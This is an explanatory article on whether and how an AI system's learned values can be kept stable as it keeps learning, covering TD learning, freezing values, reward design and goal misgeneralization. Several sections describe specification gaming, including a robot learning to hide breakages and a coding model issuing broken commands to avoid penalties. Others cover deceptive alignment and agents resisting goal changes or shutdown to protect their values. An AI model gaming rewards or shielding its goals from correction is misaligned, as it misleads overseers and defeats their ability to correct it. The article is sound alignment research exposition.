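# Keeping learned values stable while an AI system keeps learning

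## Learned values, continued learning and changing situations

An AI system built by machine learning gets its motivations from training rather than from written rules. Training adjusts numbers inside the system until it picks actions that score well, and whatever then steers its choices serves as its values. Developers deploy the system and expect those values to stay the same while it learns new facts, meets new situations and, in some designs, continues training. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, study whether that expectation is sound. Their work includes theory about agents that nobody has built yet and experiments on language models. In this literature, "value" and "desire" mean whatever makes an agent favour one plan over another, whether or not it has feelings.

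### The parts of a learning agent

A robot that clears up a family's kitchen has a world-model, which is its learned picture of how things work, such as that plates go in the left cupboard, a wet glass slips and the dishwasher takes two hours. Its reward function is code, written by programmers, that scores what happens, with perhaps ten points for a clear table and minus five for a breakage. Because those scores arrive only after the event, the robot also needs a value function, or critic, which is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation or a plan. Its policy, also learned, is the rule that turns a situation into an action. For this robot, the rule is roughly to do whatever the value function rates highest.

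A standard way to train the value function is temporal-difference (TD) learning, which corrects the forecast after every step:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

V(s) is the forecast for the present situation s, r is the reward just received, and s′ is the next situation. γ discounts later rewards, and α, the learning rate, sets how far one experience moves the forecast. Suppose the robot forecasts 5 points for carrying eight plates at once, tries it, drops one, and the attempt ends with a reward of −5. The error is −10, and with α = 0.1 the forecast falls from 5 to 4. With α = 0, the forecast would stay at 5 no matter how many times the robot dropped a plate.

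An agent's learned-value motivation system is the part that judges plans in this learned way. It is "fixed" when it no longer updates. The system need not produce a single number. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI modelled on the brain, uses the term "thought assessor" for one component of a multi-part value function. Each thought assessor learns to score the agent's current thought on one property, such as honesty.

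### Learning facts and learning desires

Much of the theory concerns what Byrnes calls brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that has the full range of human intellectual abilities and learns by the same principles as the brain. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) distinguishes two learning algorithms that run all the time in a person and would also run in such a machine. The first learns about the world from the senses and finds good plans given the agent's current beliefs and desires. The second, temporal-difference (TD) learning or something similar, uses the reward function to update the desires themselves. For example, hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda gives someone a new belief without changing their desires, while trying a new activity and enjoying it gives them a new desire. Desires can also fade, as when old pleasures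 lose their appeal during depression.

Belief learning also changes behaviour, so it is easy to confuse with value learning. If the family moves the glasses and the robot notices, it will go to a different cupboard tomorrow, although its values have not changed.

A programmer could in principle switch off either algorithm by setting its learning rate to zero. Byrnes rules this out for belief learning because, in his opinion, an agent has to keep learning how the world works to get anything important done. This is hard to dispute. Without belief learning, the robot would look for glasses in the old cupboard every evening, could not figure out an unfamiliar dishwasher, and would repeat any plan that rested on a wrong prediction. A machine that does scientific research would be even worse off, since its job is to discover things that were not in any training set. Switching off desire learning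 seems less harmful to him, because an agent can still plan ahead with the desires it has, and the change would mainly affect learned habits.

### Two architectures

All this assumes a machine that stores beliefs and desires separately. Byrnes's series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022, revised through 2026) describes the brain as a form of model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from reward and plans with a world-model. *Two subsystems*, the third post in the series, assigns the reward signal to the hypothalamus and brainstem, less than a tenth of the brain, where evolution has hard-coded drives such as hunger. The rest of the brain, including the cortex, starts with no knowledge and learns within a lifetime. A goal such as getting out of debt needs both subsystems, because the brainstem does not represent debt and learning must attach the drive to a concept that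 the cortex has built.

Programmers of a brain-like AGI could read every line of its reward function, but the agent's desires would be based on concepts it had learned itself. Its values would be hard to keep stable because those concepts would keep changing.

The picture is Byrnes's own synthesis, and parts of it are disputed. In his 2026 announcement, *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he says that most evolutionary psychologists, and cognitive scientists such as Joshua Tenenbaum, would probably reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. He guesses that superintelligent brain-like AGI will arrive in 5 to 25 years, but he has almost no confidence in that estimate.

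A large language model (LLM) has no such division. It is one network of weights, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. Training first adjusts the weights to predict human text, then adjusts them further, often by reinforcement learning on people's ratings of the model's answers. The review *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that weights tie knowledge, procedure and policy together too tightly in one static artifact. A developer who wants to hold a model's honesty fixed while it learns chemistry has no separate learning rate for honesty that they could set to zero.

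The weights are also only part of what steers the model. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, write the policy as π<sub>θ</sub>(· | c), the probabilities of the model's possible actions given its weights θ and its context c. The context is all the text in front of the model: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any notes from earlier sessions. A change to either θ or c can change what the model does. *Memento-Skills* (2026) gives the formula for an agent with unchanging weights and a growing memory M:

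$$\pi(a \mid s, M) = \sum_{c \in M} \mu(c \mid s, M)\; p_{\text{LLM}}(a \mid s, c)$$

Here μ is the probability that the agent retrieves item c from memory in situation s, and p<sub>LLM</sub> is the probability that the model then takes action a. Suppose a language model controls the kitchen robot, and it inspects plates for cracks 90% of the time after reading a note about cracked plates and 30% of the time after reading a note about saving time. If the agent always retrieves the note about cracks, the inspection rate is 90%. If notes about saving time accumulate until the agent retrieves the note about cracks only one time in five, the rate drops to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 42%, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

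Byrnes warns against using chatbots' good behaviour to predict how brain-like agents will behave. He argues that LLM abilities come overwhelmingly from imitating human text, which also gives LLMs a tendency to interpret instructions as people ordinarily would. A brain-like agent would learn from reward and planning, without that help from imitation. Conversely, the plan to freeze desires while beliefs keep changing is hard to apply to LLMs, because it needs desires and beliefs to be in separate structures. Byrnes himself calls the line between desires and behaviour fuzzy and controversial for models that learn from human ratings. The separation is uncertain even for AGI. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, expects a single learned structure that mixes beliefs and desires, so anyone who wanted to freeze the desires would first have to find them.

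Some arguments apply to both. An imperfect reward function pushes any sufficiently capable learner to exploit its loopholes, which researchers call specification gaming, and training on a limited set of situations doesn't settle how any learner will behave in others. Byrnes's reasons for worrying less about LLMs also depend on imitation, so they should weaken as developers add more reinforcement learning, though nobody knows by how much.

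### Distribution shift and continual learning

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it now meets. The kitchen robot faces one if it trained in adults-only homes and then enters a home with a toddler. A situation can be strange and still be in distribution. Byrnes points out that internet text is full of science fiction, so a question about a futuristic scenario may be well within what an LLM has seen, whereas today's world would be out of distribution for an ancient Egyptian.

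Continual learning is learning that continues after deployment, through changed weights or stored memories. (In an older, narrower sense, the phrase refers to how a network keeps its general abilities while its tasks change.) Continual learning complicates safety work because developers do most of their testing before release. Stephanie Chan (2025) said in the keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that many existing methods of evaluation and alignment assume a single static base model.

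How easily people can check what an AI agent has learned depends largely on where the agent keeps it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes four such places. Text in the context window takes effect at once but is lost when the session ends, unless something saves it. An external store, such as a folder of notes or a database, survives between sessions, and a person can read, correct or delete single entries. Internal activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it reads, can also be stored, but people can hardly inspect them and they work only with the model that produced them. Weight updates need no retrieval and may generalize beyond the case that prompted them. However, they take more computation, no one can easily trace or remove a single lesson, and they risk catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learned behaviour when a network trains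 on something new.

Mirtaheri and colleagues directly compared learning from stored text with learning through weight updates. Their agent, built on the 9-billion-weight model Qwen3.5-9B, worked through 109 tasks in four settings: a code repository, a suite of apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. It learned only from its own attempts and the resulting feedback, and it was scored on each task before it could learn from that task. It succeeded 28.8% of the time without adaptation, 49.4% with the best method of replaying earlier attempts as text, and 51.6% when reinforcement learning on the weights was added to the replay. The side effects matter more for values than the scores do. With old attempts in view, the agent looked things up less, as one would hope, but it also often skipped inspecting and verifying the task at hand, which nobody had asked it to do. The weight updates helped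 to restore those checks. This is one small model, and the size of the effects may not carry over to larger ones.

Deployed agents in late 2026 learn mainly through text. *Memento-Skills* reports that most LLM agents run with frozen weights because continual updates are costly and complex, and *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* also treats fixed weights as the norm. Neither paper counted how many deployed products work this way. Agents can learn a good deal through text. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with frozen weights and an external memory of verdicts and corrections solved 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks.

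Users do receive models with updated weights, but the developer makes the updates. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor retrains its coding model Composer on live use. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from interactions with the current version, converts users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the weights. It tests every update before releasing it, and a full cycle takes about five hours. Composer does not learn separately for each user. In a comparison on live users, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

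Models that change their own weights are still confined to the laboratory. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), a team from six American universities had a 27-billion-weight model edit its own weights without training. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions either made no edit or broke themselves, and the newspaper found no independent replication.

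### Three routes to failure

An agent's situation can change even when the agent does not. A kitchen robot that learned in adults' homes to keep bleach on a low shelf goes on doing so after a toddler arrives. The reward function may have had no mistakes, because nothing in those homes made the low shelf a bad place. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when training correctly rewards the intended goal but the agent competently pursues an unintended one in new situations. Byrnes describes it as motivation that goes awry because the desires fail to update.

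An agent's concepts can change even when its values stay fixed. Suppose a robot wants "clean" worktops and has learned "clean" as "free of visible dirt". Once it finds out about bacteria, "clean" could mean either free of visible dirt or free of bacteria too. Byrnes describes concepts as fuzzy bundles of associations that change as an agent learns and thinks, and he compares a motivation system built on them to a building on shifting sand. In the extreme case, called an ontological crisis, the agent replaces the whole world-model in which its goal had a meaning. Extending the old concept to the new world-model is called concept extrapolation. Freezing the values doesn't prevent these changes, because the agent must keep updating its beliefs, and those updates change its concepts.

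Further learning can also overwrite the values themselves. Composer's reward depended partly on the edits it made and never penalized it for code it had not written, so the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. The editing rate would have fallen steeply if Cursor's engineers had not noticed the trend and changed the reward function. They had already found the model deliberately issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training system discarded those examples and so did not penalize the failure. Jackson and colleagues report what Composer did, which is not enough to tell whether anything that could be called a value had changed or only a habit, though the result was the same for a user who wanted the edit.

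Stopping the updates would prevent that kind of damage, but the robot would then be unable to revise its values when the toddler arrives or when "clean" turns out to mean more than one thing.

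## Choosing whether to freeze learned values

Developers of a learning agent can let its desires keep updating, stop the updates at some point, or block only certain updates. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes compares this updating to sculpting. Each update from the reward function carves the agent's desires closer to whatever that function scores highly. Over-sculpting makes the desires fit the reward function too well, including its mistakes, while under-sculpting leaves them unfinished or out of date. Byrnes clarifies this problem but does not solve it.

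### How updating teaches an agent the flaws in its reward function

The kitchen robot's reward function deducts five points for a breakage. Suppose the code registers a breakage only when someone in the family reports one, because that was the easiest thing to program. After dropping a plate, the robot can tell the family or push the pieces under the fridge. Its early training left it with a dislike of hiding things, so it forecasts 4 points for telling and −1 for hiding. Learning agents sometimes try options they rate poorly, in case the rating is wrong, and one day the robot hides the pieces. Nobody notices. The reward is 0, and the robot goes back to ordinary tidying, for which its forecast is 10. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the temporal-difference rule V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)] gives:

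$$V(\text{hide}) \leftarrow -1 + 0.1\,[\,0 + 0.9 \times 10 - (-1)\,] = 0$$

One unnoticed breakage has moved the forecast for hiding from −1 to 0. Hiding earns 9 under this code, and if the other numbers stay the same, each further unnoticed breakage moves the forecast a tenth of the remaining distance to 9. Telling the family earns −5 + 0.9 × 10, or 4. The forecast for hiding passes 4 at the seventh unnoticed breakage, and from then on the robot hides breakages because it prefers to. The learning algorithm has worked properly, since the robot's forecasts have become more accurate. But they are forecasts of the reward function as written, and no term in that function represents what the programmers intended.

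With α = 0, the forecast for hiding stays at −1. The robot may still find out that hiding a plate never reduces its reward, but it keeps telling the family. It also keeps planning and learning where the glasses are. But setting α to 0 also blocks lessons that the programmers would want it to learn. If a toddler reaches the bleach on the low shelf and the reward function deducts 100 points, the robot still rates the low shelf as highly as before.

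The hidden plates are a small case of specification gaming, and Byrnes gives larger ones. A machine rewarded for human approval might kidnap people's families to extract approval, and one rewarded for signs of happiness might alter people so that they show more of those signs. Wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal, is also specification gaming. Byrnes doubts that careful drafting can remove the problem, and he challenges readers to write down a reward function for human well-being so that he can explain how an AGI would game it. This challenge does not prove that no good reward function exists. His stronger argument is that the longer the two learning algorithms run, the closer the agent gets to any loophole there is. Cursor's engineers saw this happen when Composer learned to issue broken commands that its training system did not penalize.

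### What freezing costs

Suppose the programmers set α to zero after three months. The robot will always own up if it has hidden six plates by then, but it never will if it has hidden seven, and later penalties won't change that. Two robots with identical code, in similar kitchens, could end up with opposite values because one explored a little earlier. Byrnes calls this path-dependence. Developers who let updating run to its limit can at least read the reward function and ask which strategies would score well. But a frozen agent's values depend on what it happened to learn first, which depends on its training environment, the built-in biases of its learning algorithm and perhaps even the random numbers used to initialize it.

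The robot frozen after its seventh plate has already learned the loophole, and it still can't learn about toddlers. We therefore can't rely on a well-chosen stopping date to balance the two dangers.

Byrnes thinks the main drawback of freezing values is that the agent then has to extend them to new cases without guidance. He considers path-dependence a lesser drawback. People usually want an AGI to care about something like "helpfulness" or "human flourishing", and such concepts become ambiguous when circumstances change enough. A person who meets an unfamiliar case thinks it over and keeps consulting innate social reactions, while a frozen agent has only the associations it had when the updates stopped and whatever its code does with them.

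Researchers disagree about how bad the result of freezing an AGI's values would be. Some expect human extinction, while others expect an AGI that slowly goes off course, makes philosophical mistakes or brings about a good future that could have been much better. Byrnes leans towards the drastic forecasts but admits that he has little crisp argument for them. By contrast, researchers who worry about specification gaming mostly agree that its failures would be extreme, with a superintelligent happiness-maximizer causing human extinction. If the milder forecasts about frozen values are right, a developer who trusts neither the reward function nor the frozen values should prefer to freeze.

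### Why stopping early does not solve it

Early stopping, a standard machine learning technique, looks like a way to keep learned values stable. A network trained too long on the same data starts to overfit, meaning that it memorizes accidents of the data, so engineers stop training while it still captures only the broad pattern. This works when the true pattern is simpler than the accidents and the network therefore learns it first. Wentworth's 2020 post "Alignment by Default" describes a similar, hopeful scenario in which an AGI would find human values simpler to represent than the quirks of the process that collected the data, so a technique that favours simplicity would leave it with the values.

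Byrnes doubts that the desires people want an AI to learn are simpler than the alternatives. For example, "don't be misleading" and "don't get caught being misleading" both require a model of what the other person believes, so neither is obviously simpler. He is fairly sure that an AGI would learn the second one first, because getting caught immediately and visibly annoys the other person. In that case the agent would have the wrong desire from its first update, and stopping early would not prevent it. The example of the robot with the plates made early stopping look better than it is, because that robot began with a dislike of hiding things. If its first lessons about breakages had come from annoyed faces, it would have started out trying to avoid annoyed faces.

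The same objection covers other forms of regularization, the general name for techniques that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. Developers of language models use a further kind when they train on human ratings. They add a penalty for moving away from the model's earlier behaviour:

$$\text{maximize}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here π is the policy in training, π₀ is the policy before this training began, D<sub>KL</sub> measures how far the two differ in the probabilities they give to actions, and β sets how strongly that difference is penalized. The penalty makes sense because the ratings are reliable only for behaviour similar to what people rated. Byrnes regards it as a separate subject because it constrains behaviour, while he is concerned with desires. For example, he wants to visit Paris but never has, so the desire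 has not yet affected his travels, though it may one day.

He also rejects the penalty because he expects AGIs to need inventive plans to compete with out-of-control AGIs that have no such penalty. Not every developer has that problem. A company that makes kitchen robots, for example, might gladly give up some inventiveness for predictability.

### Inserting a desire and protecting it

Developers could insert a good desire by hand instead of waiting for training to produce one. Byrnes proposed this in "Plan for mediocre alignment" (2023). The developers would let the AGI learn about the world until it has a concept such as "human flourishing". They would find that concept with interpretability tools, which help work out what the activity inside a network represents, and then edit the value function to make the concept an extremely strong desire. After that, they could turn off desire learning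 altogether, but Byrnes thinks it more realistic to patch the learning algorithm so that the inserted desire can never fade and no other desire can come close to it in strength.

The patch would let an agent keep acquiring useful minor desires. Suppose the kitchen robot rates a plan by adding up the values of its parts, and the programmers fix "the family is deceived" at −100. Updating can still raise the value of hiding a plate to 9, but a plan that includes both scores −91. Byrnes adds that if an AGI's habits turn out to need new desires, developers can keep those desires too weak to outweigh the important ones.

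All of this depends on finding the right concept. The neurons that activate when someone in a video talks about human flourishing might represent flourishing itself or just people talking about it. The timing is also difficult, because the AGI must be clever enough to have the concept but not yet clever enough to obstruct the edit.

Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed a related strategy called "Just Retarget the Search". He assumes that a capable AI contains a general search process, a part that takes a goal and looks for ways to achieve it, and that people could point this process at a different goal. He also assumes that the AI's own concepts will roughly match human ones. Developers would find the concept they want the AI to pursue, find the search process, and rewire the process to aim at that concept. This would remove the problem of an agent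 learning a goal other than the one its training was meant to teach, because people would set the goal directly, but they would still have to decide which goal to set. Wentworth guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express in an AI's internal language than "human values", and he thinks developers would have to repeat the operation regularly during training. He does not consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

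In the comments, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubts that the systems people care about will contain such a search process. A network that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, so the result would depend mostly on which plans it considered. If habits shaped by the old goal generate those plans, a network given a new goal at the final step can only pick the least bad of them. Wentworth replies that many shortcuts serve any goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance, ignoring walls, is a useful guide to every destination. He also notes that people can plan an office one week and ship books abroad the next. Shah eventually agrees that a network could be built as Wentworth imagines, but still expects real systems to be more specialized. Another commenter points to the chess program Stockfish, whose tables of solved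 endgames would be worthless if its goal changed to owning as many pawns as possible. A retargeted AI might work but still lose to rivals that had specialized from the start.

This disagreement matters less for brain-like AGI, because Byrnes expects programmers to write the planning algorithm and put the value function in its own part of the code. But he has become more pessimistic about his own plan since 2023, because protecting the desire would not stop the concept behind it from changing.

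### Updating only in selected conditions

Byrnes thinks that human compassion shows how a mind can learn what is good and bad and then keep the lesson. He asks readers to imagine a supernatural being who offers him a new bargain every day. On the first day, he can prevent 100,000 HIV infections by letting a speck of dust land in the eye of an alien he will never meet. He accepts. By the tenth day, he would have to sacrifice a planet of billions of happy aliens to get his spouse a bubble tea. He refuses, although nobody would ever know. An AGI in a laboratory faces a similar series of choices when it finds that small, undetected rule violations bring reward. Reinforcement learning trains it to commit them and to move on to larger ones.

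Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviourist" if it depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world, like the robot's, which scores reported breakages. A non-behaviourist reward function also depends on what the agent is thinking. When Byrnes thinks about the aliens' suffering, for example, his brain immediately produces negative reward, whether or not anyone is watching. He argues that behaviourist reward functions will always lead to a misaligned AGI, so any safe AGI trained by reinforcement learning would need a non-behaviourist one. He does not think this is sufficient, because curiosity also rewards an agent for its thoughts and, in his opinion, makes misalignment worse.

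For this to work, the brain has to recognize a thought about somebody who is out of sight. Byrnes's hypothesis is that innate detectors respond to faces, voices and touch, and that they train a second, learned detector. The learned one updates when a person is physically present. When nobody is there its learning rate drops to zero, but it keeps running and responds to thoughts that resemble what it learned before. In symbols, with P as the strength of its response to the thought of a friend and y as the signal from the innate detectors:

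$$P \leftarrow P + \alpha_t\,(y - P), \qquad \alpha_t = \begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if a person is present}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose P is 0.8 and the friend moves abroad. The innate detectors detect no face when she comes to mind, so y is 0. If learning continued at α = 0.1, twenty such thoughts would bring P down to about 0.1, and her troubles would hardly register any more. If α<sub>t</sub> is zero instead, P stays at 0.8. Byrnes suggests this is partly why most people do not gradually learn to cheat their absent friends.

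The same arrangement can preserve a mistake. If just the idea of a spider sets off strong fear, the brain gets no signal that garden spiders are harmless, and the fear may survive thousands of harmless encounters. The writer Scott Alexander calls such cases trapped priors. Correcting them may require carefully designed exposure therapy, which suggests that an AGI built this way would need something similar.

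Byrnes (2026) has since withdrawn part of his interpretation, writing in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that he had drawn too close a connection between pausing updates and being nice. Paused updates by themselves produce phobias and aversion to risk. He refuses the tenth bargain because his reward function points at the right thing, his belief about whether the aliens are happy. The correction weakens the case for selective freezing as a source of good values, though freezing can still help preserve good values that come from somewhere else.

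A kitchen robot with a non-behaviourist reward function would lose points for thinking of a plan in which the family ends up misled, so getting away with concealment seven times would no longer teach it to hide plates. But the programmers would need a detector for such thoughts, and they would have to decide whether it should keep learning. If it does, the robot may come across thoughts that mislead the family without triggering the detector. If it does not, the robot's concepts will change until the detector no longer picks up such thoughts. Byrnes calls this the visceral reaction updating dilemma. It is the same choice the programmers faced over the agent's desires, now applied to the detector that helps to train them.

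### Continued updating with a better reward function

Developers could let an AI system's learned values keep updating if its reward function had no dangerous loopholes. In 2025 Byrnes called for a research field of reward function design, and much of his work since then concerns the rewards that make people kind. He would like to adapt two of these for an AGI. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. Approval Reward applies when the other person is thinking about oneself. It leads people to want the good opinion of friends and idols, and to feel pride when they imagine that approval. He would leave out the counterparts of these rewards for enemies, which make people enjoy an enemy's suffering and pick fights.

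Sympathy Reward alone would be dangerous in a powerful AGI, which could strap people to tables and drug them to give them as much pleasure as possible. Byrnes looks to Approval Reward to counter this danger, because a person who takes pride in being honest and respecting other people's wishes doesn't treat those things as means to a later result. Someone can even want to look good in the eyes of a cartoon character, which they couldn't achieve by brainwashing the character.

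*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes what could go wrong, partly as an argument between an optimist and a pessimist. The AGI might care about the wrong things, ignoring people as people ignore bacteria or lavishing resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Its honesty might depend on a small chance of getting caught, which would vanish once it became far more powerful than everyone around it. Or the desire for pleasure might win in the long run by slowly shifting social norms in its favour. On the last point, the optimist argues that an extremely strong Sympathy Reward would override every other motive and an extremely weak one would do nothing, so some strength in between should work. Byrnes concedes that this argument is not conclusive and that nobody knows the right strength.

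Approval has the same weakness as the robot's breakage rule. If an AGI admires someone called Hugh and wants his approval, every rewarding experience it has includes Hugh approving, but only some include honesty. The AGI is therefore likely to learn to make a good impression. Byrnes has more hope for pride that starts from something the agent already likes. An AGI that innately dislikes confusion and delights in understanding might come to admire others who do too, and then take pride in finding out the truth and telling it. His favourite plan is to build such an AGI, which he calls a truth-seeking disagreeable nerd, and have it work out with people how to protect the world from dangerous superintelligence. He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but thinks the others are worse.

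Building it would take several things that do not exist yet. The AGI would need concepts that correspond to human emotions, and these would have to be labelled so that the reward code could use them. Byrnes knows of no complete model of human emotions that could supply the labels. The AGI would also have to pay attention to real people, perhaps through face and voice detectors and a small innate reward for noticing them. Sympathy could then develop from watching videos, but a desire for approval would require conversations in which people react to what the AGI does. Programmers could at least choose whose approval counted.

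None of this has experimental support from a working AGI. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* praises Byrnes's account of the brain and agrees that neuroscience could show how a steering system aligns a learning one, but it doesn't test the reward functions. A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* thinks Byrnes gives innate drives too much credit. In the commenter's view, people absorb much of their morality from culture and explicit reasoning, first into their picture of the world and then, through experience, into their feelings. For instance, few people before the eighteenth century had utilitarian intuitions, but some now feel them strongly. If the commenter is right, an AGI could pick up good values from human writing without a copy of human instincts.

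*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motives need only together produce safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, meaning those that give it a chance to go rogue. This is a considerably weaker requirement, but the essay acknowledges that its argument does not address an AI that pretends to be aligned, or one that has long-term goals and finds a harmful plan its other motives happen to permit.

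### The agent's own interest in keeping its values

An AI system may also help decide whether its learned values are frozen. If it understands how it learns, it can predict that an experience will change its desires and judge that change by its current desires. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems, whatever their design, would protect their utility functions (the formal statement of what they want) from modification unless their designers explicitly counteracted this tendency. For example, a robot that wants to play chess would resist a change that made it want to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

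Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written on AI risk since before the field had a name, made the same argument in 2016 with a story about Gandhi. As Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* tells it, someone offers Gandhi a pill that will make him want to kill people. Gandhi does not want people to die and can foresee what he would do after taking the pill, so he refuses. More generally, an agent with utility function U should accept a replacement U′ only if

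$$\mathbb{E}[\,U \mid \text{pursue } U'\,] > \mathbb{E}[\,U \mid \text{pursue } U\,]$$

U appears on both sides of the inequality, so a system judges a change of goals by the goals it has now. A machine that makes paperclips would refuse to become a staple maker because it would then produce very few paperclips. The same inequality also covers cases where a system would accept a change. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), from Omohundro's own website, mentions systems so poor that they would sell a change of goals to an advertiser, and defeated military systems that would give up some goals to avoid destruction. If the paperclip machine expects its owners to shut it down unless it agrees to make staples half the time, it will make more paperclips by agreeing.

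Arbital distinguishes wanting stable preferences from having them, since an agent may lack the skill to modify itself without accidentally changing its goals. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) provides some related evidence from language models. It calls a property reflectively stable if an AI preserves it when given the choice to modify itself. Among the models of that time, larger and more capable ones tended to have less stable preferences. This is weak evidence against Yudkowsky's argument, because those models are now several generations old and having unstable preferences is different from being willing to have them changed. But it does suggest that greater capability won't necessarily bring stability.

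An agent can protect its desires without changing its own code. Byrnes has never tried cigarettes because he does not want to become addicted, and he calls this deliberate incomplete exploration. A kitchen robot that valued honesty and understood the temporal-difference rule would see that hiding plates would teach it to like hiding plates, so it would never start. A machine could also act more directly than people can, by changing its own learning rate, building a successor with different update code, or inspecting each update before it takes effect and cancelling the ones it dislikes.

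Whether developers should welcome this depends on the values the agent is protecting. If they are good, the agent can help guard against flaws in its own reward function. Byrnes cites Thane Ruthenis and Alex Turner, who both published hopeful scenarios of this kind in 2022. An agent with bad values can use the same foresight to avoid correction. A robot that has come to prefer hiding plates could take care not to drop any while the engineers are looking, and so avoid the penalty that would have changed its preference. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) describes a more serious version, deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training to keep its goals. The developers could leave α at 0.1 and still end up with an agent whose values no longer change.

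Byrnes thinks agents have a strong but not inevitable tendency to protect their desires from change. This tendency is clearest for desires about the distant future. Someone halfway through a years-long campaign for nuclear disarmament, for example, would turn down a drug that made him content with the world as it is. But agents can also have other desires, which may lead them to accept or even seek change. Although people resist indoctrination, they often welcome the way their desires shift over the decades and call it wisdom. Byrnes admits that this may be a rationalization, since people have no choice about getting older. Humans may also be a poor guide to an AGI, because few of them pursue any goal single-mindedly enough for a change in their desires to threaten it.

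Byrnes's 2026 notes describe what he calls the value drift dilemma. If developers don't lock in some present values, such as the badness of torture, they can't predict what an AGI will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. If they do, they rule out moral growth and build something brittle. Byrnes finds both options intuitively unacceptable, but he points out that humanity faces the same dilemma about its own future with or without AGI. If he has to choose, he now leans towards letting values keep updating with little locked in, as human societies already do. To delay some of the shocks, he would have the AGI think about new technologies before anyone deploys them, although he suspects that hard philosophical thinking alone could upset its concepts. For the rest, he relies on the AGI to look ahead and preserve the values it cares about. It would protect bad values just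 as carefully, so developers have to instill good ones before it can defend the values it has. Byrnes says his plan still lacks test protocols, among other things.

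## When trained goals fail in new situations

An AI system can pass every test its developers run and still have learned a different value from the one they meant to teach. Suppose the kitchen robot earns 10 points for each dirty dish it puts in the dishwasher. In the training homes, everything on the table after dinner was a dirty dish, and there were no dirty dishes anywhere else. The robot would have earned the same score whether it learned to load dirty dishes or to load whatever is on the table. If it learned to load whatever is on the table, it would put a laptop in the dishwasher when it entered a home where someone had left one there.

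Freezing the robot's values would not stop it from washing the laptop, because the flaw was already in those values. If its values kept updating, the robot could learn to leave laptops alone, but only after it had washed one.

### Why training leaves the goal open

Suppose the robot's value function looks at two features of an object. Let d be 1 for a dirty dish and 0 for anything else, and let t be 1 for an object on the table and 0 for an object elsewhere. The forecast for loading the object is

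$$V = w_d\,d + w_t\,t$$

Every object that earned the 10 points had d = t = 1, so any two weights that add up to 10 forecast the reward perfectly. Weights of 10 and 0 make the robot seek dirty dishes, while weights of 0 and 10 make it seek things from the table. Temporal-difference learning changes a forecast only when it is wrong, so even a thousand more dinners of the same kind would not favour either pair. For the laptop, d is 0 and t is 1, so the forecast is w<sub>t</sub>. If both weights started at zero and rose together, w<sub>t</sub> is now 5, which is more than the 0 points for leaving the laptop where it is.

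Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe the general case, in which two settings of a network's weights score equally well on the training data but behave differently on new data. Which of them training produces depends on chance and on the network's inductive biases, its built-in tendencies to learn some patterns before others. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a formal lemma stating that if training is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially different one, it may produce an agent that pursues the other goal in new situations.

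It is harder to say how likely this is. Krakovna and Kramar constructed a situation outside training in which most of the reward functions that fit an agent's training would not favour letting people shut it down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that their argument assumes, roughly, that the agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits. Real learning algorithms are much more likely to produce some of these functions than others, so counting them is a poor guide to which one an agent will learn.

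### Losing competence and keeping it

Shah and colleagues show two different failures in one agent. It moves through a simulated landscape and must visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the start. In training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the edge of the map. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent steered around the obstacles as skilfully as before and followed the bot from one penalty to the next, even though it could observe the penalties. Its score ended far below zero, whereas an agent that stood still or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

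Only the second failure is goal misgeneralization. Their definition requires that the agent still have the abilities needed for the intended task, or be able to regain them with a little tuning, while its behaviour fits some other goal. It doesn't require the agent to represent that goal internally or to desire anything.

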